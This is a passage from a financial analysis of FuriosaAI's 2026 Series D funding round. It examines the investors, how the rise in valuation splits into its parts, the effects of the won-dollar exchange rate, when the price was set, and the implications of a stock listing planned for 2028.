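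That history could also have made Infinitum hope that someone would pay billions for another inference team, as Nvidia had. If a large buyer wanted FuriosaAI's engineers, the shares could be worth buying at a $2.9 billion valuation even if the company never made much money from its chips. But Paik turned Meta down in 2025, and the South Korean state now holds a large stake in a company it considers strategic, so a sale to a foreign buyer has probably become harder.

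QUDA Capital Partners, a Singapore firm, is less independent. Its founder, Charlie Foo, was a senior executive at Nvidia and at Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, and is now Principal Advisor to FuriosaAI. He presumably knows more about FuriosaAI than the other foreign investors do, and he understands Nvidia, its main competitor. But he has an interest in FuriosaAI's success beyond QUDA's shares, so his firm's investment is weak evidence that an outsider would find the price fair.

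Cisco Investments, owned by the American networking equipment maker, comes closest to the strategic investors that FuriosaAI was looking for in January. NeoFort Holding, from Abu Dhabi, supplied the Middle Eastern money. The other two, Jericho Capital and Worldline Capital, are American technology investors.

#### Existing shareholders

Existing shareholders, who had seen FuriosaAI's accounts and its progress with RNGD, still bought 170 billion won of shares at about three times the price of the previous summer. That is half as much as the company had raised from all investors in the nine years before. Nextrans and Kakao Investment, which had first invested in the bridge round, both invested again.

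But existing shareholders have a second motive, because they can afford to overpay a little for a few new shares if doing so helps raise the reported value of the many they already own. Korea Development Bank put 30 billion won into the bridge round. At the Series D price, those shares are worth about 89 billion won, a paper gain of 59 billion. The bank invested about another 30 billion won, half of that gain, in the round that set the new price.

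Existing shareholders, including the founders and staff, didn't buy enough to keep their combined stake either. It fell from 100% to about 83%. This is normal, because founders rarely buy shares in their own rounds and small venture funds run out of money, but it meant that FuriosaAI needed outsiders for four fifths of the round.

Yong Jung Park, a partner at NAVER Ventures, explained the firm's investment by saying that it looks for the moment when a technology company "moves from proving its technology to proving its business", and that it could help FuriosaAI most in North America. At the time, FuriosaAI had announced no American customer for RNGD cards in its own name, only the American company I/ONX for a site in Sweden, so this help would be valuable if it led to one.

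### Splitting the rise into its parts

The valuation rose from $735 million to about $2.9 billion, a 3.9-fold increase. Dina, following Bloomberg, rounded this up to a quadrupling. Part of the increase is the money investors had just paid in.

| | In won | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money valuation, July 2025 | 1 trillion | $735 million |
| Pre-money valuation, Series D | 2.98 trillion | $2.28 billion |
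| New money | 820 billion | $620 million |
| Post-money valuation, Series D | 3.8 trillion | $2.9 billion |
| Headline increase | 3.8 times | 3.9 times |
| Step-up | 3.0 times | 3.1 times |

The valuation rose by $2.165 billion. New cash accounts for $620 million of this, or 29%, and the higher value of existing shares accounts for the other $1.545 billion. In won, the valuation rose by 2.8 trillion, of which 820 billion, also 29%, was new cash.

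These figures are based on the assumption that $735 million is a post-money valuation, which is consistent with the pre-money valuation of 830 billion won that Wowtale and The Asia Business Daily reported for the bridge round.

The step-up is the better measure of a shareholder's gain. The Series D valuation and share price imply that about 1.75 million shares existed before the round. If that number hadn't changed since July 2025, a share cost about 570,000 won then, compared with 1,699,449 won in the Series D. Somebody who put 10 million won into the bridge round would now hold shares worth about 30 million won on paper, not 38 or 40 million.

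Unlike the rest of the valuation, the cash also has an undisputed value. Of the 3.8 trillion won, 820 billion was in the bank once the last investor had paid. The remaining 2.98 trillion won was the investors' estimate of what everything else was worth, including two chip designs, the software, a few customers, a plan for a third chip and whatever remained of the earlier funding. FuriosaAI will spend the cash on RNGD cards and engineering over the next two years. If those turn out to be worth less than they cost, the part of the valuation that was cash will shrink too.

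### What the exchange rate added

FuriosaAI fixed its share price in won in June and announced its valuation in dollars in October. TXF's 30 June report on the Export-Import Bank's investment converted 20 billion won to $12.88 million, or about 1,553 won to the dollar. FuriosaAI's October figures imply a rate of 1,323. The won therefore gained about 17% against the dollar in four months, which raised the dollar value of every FuriosaAI share.

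The table converts the same 3.8 trillion won valuation into dollars at the exchange rates sources used on different dates. The March rate comes from Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round as First Direct Investment* (2026).

| Date of the exchange rate | Won to the dollar | 3.8 trillion won in dollars | Multiple of $735 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,360 | $2.79 billion | 3.8 |
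| January 2026 | 1,480 | $2.57 billion | 3.5 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,508 | $2.52 billion | 3.4 |
| End of June 2026 | 1,553 | $2.45 billion | 3.3 |
| October 2026 | 1,323 | $2.87 billion | 3.9 |

At the exchange rate at the end of June, FuriosaAI's valuation of 3.8 trillion won would have been $2.45 billion, and journalists would have written that it had more than tripled. The won's rise after the company set its price added about $430 million to the October figure. The $2.9 billion is also rounded up from about $2.87 billion at the October rate.

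The exchange rate explains roughly $80 million, not $430 million, of the $2.165 billion rise in FuriosaAI's valuation between July 2025 and October 2026. The won fell by about 12% between July 2025 and June 2026, then more than recovered, ending about 3% above its July 2025 level. The currency matters much more when comparing a dollar figure from the spring or early summer of 2026 with one from October.

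Dollar figures from the middle of the process are also unreliable because of inconsistent currency conversion. In its January article, KoreaTechDesk converted $500 million to 740 billion won and, a few lines later, 3 trillion won to $2.3 billion. At the first rate, 3 trillion won was about $2 billion.

The stronger won also increased the money's buying power in dollars. At the June rate, 820 billion won would have bought $528 million, $92 million less than in October. FuriosaAI pays TSMC in Taiwan to make its processors and Broadcom in the United States to help develop its next chip, and it probably pays much of both bills in dollars. The money will buy more than it would have at the June rate if FuriosaAI converted it in October or if the exchange rate stays at its October level.

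The effect was the opposite for foreign investors. One share cost $1,094 at the end of June and $1,285 in October. Those who waited until October to convert their dollars paid 17% more for the same share, and they will lose about 15% in dollar terms if the won returns to its June level, even if the share price in won doesn't change.

### When the price was set

On 20 June, Financial News reported, citing the brokerage KB Securities, that FuriosaAI was worth about 3 trillion won before the new investment and would be worth 3.8 trillion after it. The company announced exactly that valuation four months later. The agreements in Stockholm and Singapore, the plans with ASUS and the live service at Samsung SDS came in between, but none measurably changed the price.

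Later news could still have mattered to investors who hadn't yet paid. An investor who is free to withdraw in September will do so if the shares look overpriced by then. The deals of August and September can't have set the price, but they helped to confirm it by giving such investors some reason to stay while Cerebras' share price was falling.

The first January report on the new round, from Bloomberg, gave no valuation, as SiliconANGLE noted. Six days later, KoreaTechDesk wrote that industry officials estimated FuriosaAI's value at around 3 trillion won. That estimate came before FuriosaAI had received its first mass-produced cards and four months before the announcement with Broadcom, when Rebellions' latest valuation was still 1.9 trillion won.

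KoreaTechDesk didn't say whether the 3 trillion won included the new money. If it didn't, the estimate was about the same as the final pre-money valuation, and the price didn't rise during five months of mostly good news. If it included a planned 740 billion won, the pre-money valuation rose 32%, from about 2.26 trillion won in January to 2.98 trillion in June.

| Period | What happened | Possible effect on the price |
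|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to 25 January 2026 | Rebellions' round at 1.9 trillion won, Nvidia's deal with Groq, preparations for mass production | Could have produced the estimate of about 3 trillion won |
| 26 January to 23 June 2026 | First 4,000 RNGD cards, Rebellions' round at 3.4 trillion won, Cerebras' listing, the Broadcom contract, the state fund's approval | Could have persuaded investors to accept the estimate, or raised it by up to a third |
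| 24 June to 28 October 2026 | SambaNova's $11 billion round, Samsung SDS's service, the Stockholm plan, the ASUS partnership | Could only have kept investors from leaving |

On either reading, somebody was valuing FuriosaAI's shares at well over twice the bridge price in January, before most of the events of 2026. Rebellions' March valuation therefore can't have been the source of that price, though it must have made the price much easier to defend. The same goes for the National Growth Fund, which in January had not yet bought shares directly in any company.

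A good objection to this test is that the officials behind the January estimate are anonymous, and an estimate at the start of a round is often an asking price passed on by somebody close to the seller. A homeowner can ask for three times what the house next door sold for, but the number matters only if a buyer agrees. By this argument, the higher valuation was mostly due to the events between January and June, because they led investors to actually pay it.

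Both views can be partly right, with the spring's news determining whether the negotiations succeeded and the asking price roughly determining the final price. FuriosaAI had also kept its price nearly fixed during the bridge round while LG chose its chip and Meta offered to buy the company, so barely moving the price for months would be consistent with how it had raised money before.

Whoever made the January estimate also knew that FuriosaAI had announced its production target and that the first delivery from TSMC was due within days. A buyer who expected mass production to begin on time would already have included it in the price, so the delivery would have removed a risk rather than added new value.

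### The listing, now planned for 2028

Investors in a private company usually get their money back when it lists on a stock exchange or when somebody buys it. In January, FuriosaAI was considering a listing as early as 2027. It had not chosen an exchange, though KoreaTechDesk mentioned Nasdaq in New York as a possibility, and a spokesperson said the company wouldn't hurry into a listing "for numbers' sake". By late July, the company was aiming for the second half of 2028, according to 박.

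The company wanted its sales to come closer to its valuation first. In its editorial, ETNews approved of the delay and cited Kimi K3, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as one reason investors had begun to ask for proof of value for money.

The longer FuriosaAI waits to list, the more it must be worth for investors who paid 1,699,449 won a share to earn the return they want. To give them 30% a year, for example, it would have to be worth 4.9 trillion won if it listed one year after the close, or 6.4 trillion won (about $4.9 billion at October's exchange rate) if it listed after two. The second year of waiting would be worthwhile for them only if another year of sales raised the company's market value by at least 30%.

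Selling new shares would raise the required valuation further. If FuriosaAI raises another 500 billion won at the Series D price before it lists, its share count grows by 13% and the required valuation after two years becomes 7.3 trillion won. This dilution is quite likely to matter, given how much the company plans to spend on its third-generation chip. The state fund may accept a return below 30%. At 10% a year, a listing at 4.6 trillion won would be enough if the company sold no more shares before then.

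The new listing date fits the schedule for the third-generation chip fairly well. FuriosaAI expects the first samples in the first half of 2028, so investors in a listing later that year would know whether the chip worked, but not whether it sold. If the samples were late or faulty, the company would have to postpone again or list with RNGD, unveiled four years earlier, as its only product in volume production.

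A delay in the listing is harder on the oldest investors than on the newest. DSC Investment first put money into FuriosaAI in 2017 and would have waited eleven years by the second half of 2028. Venture capital funds often have to return money to their own investors after seven to ten years, so some early shareholders may want to sell before the listing. They could sell privately to other investors, who would probably ask for a discount because older shares tend to carry weaker protections than the Series D shares.

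A listing would also normally convert the Series D preferred shares into ordinary ones, and their holders would lose the right to be repaid first. FuriosaAI hasn't published the conversion terms. If they include the repricing clause that Korean founders complain about, and the clause covers a listing, Series D investors would receive extra shares in a listing priced below what they paid. Founders, staff and other holders of ordinary shares would then own a smaller part of a company that was already worth less than they had thought.
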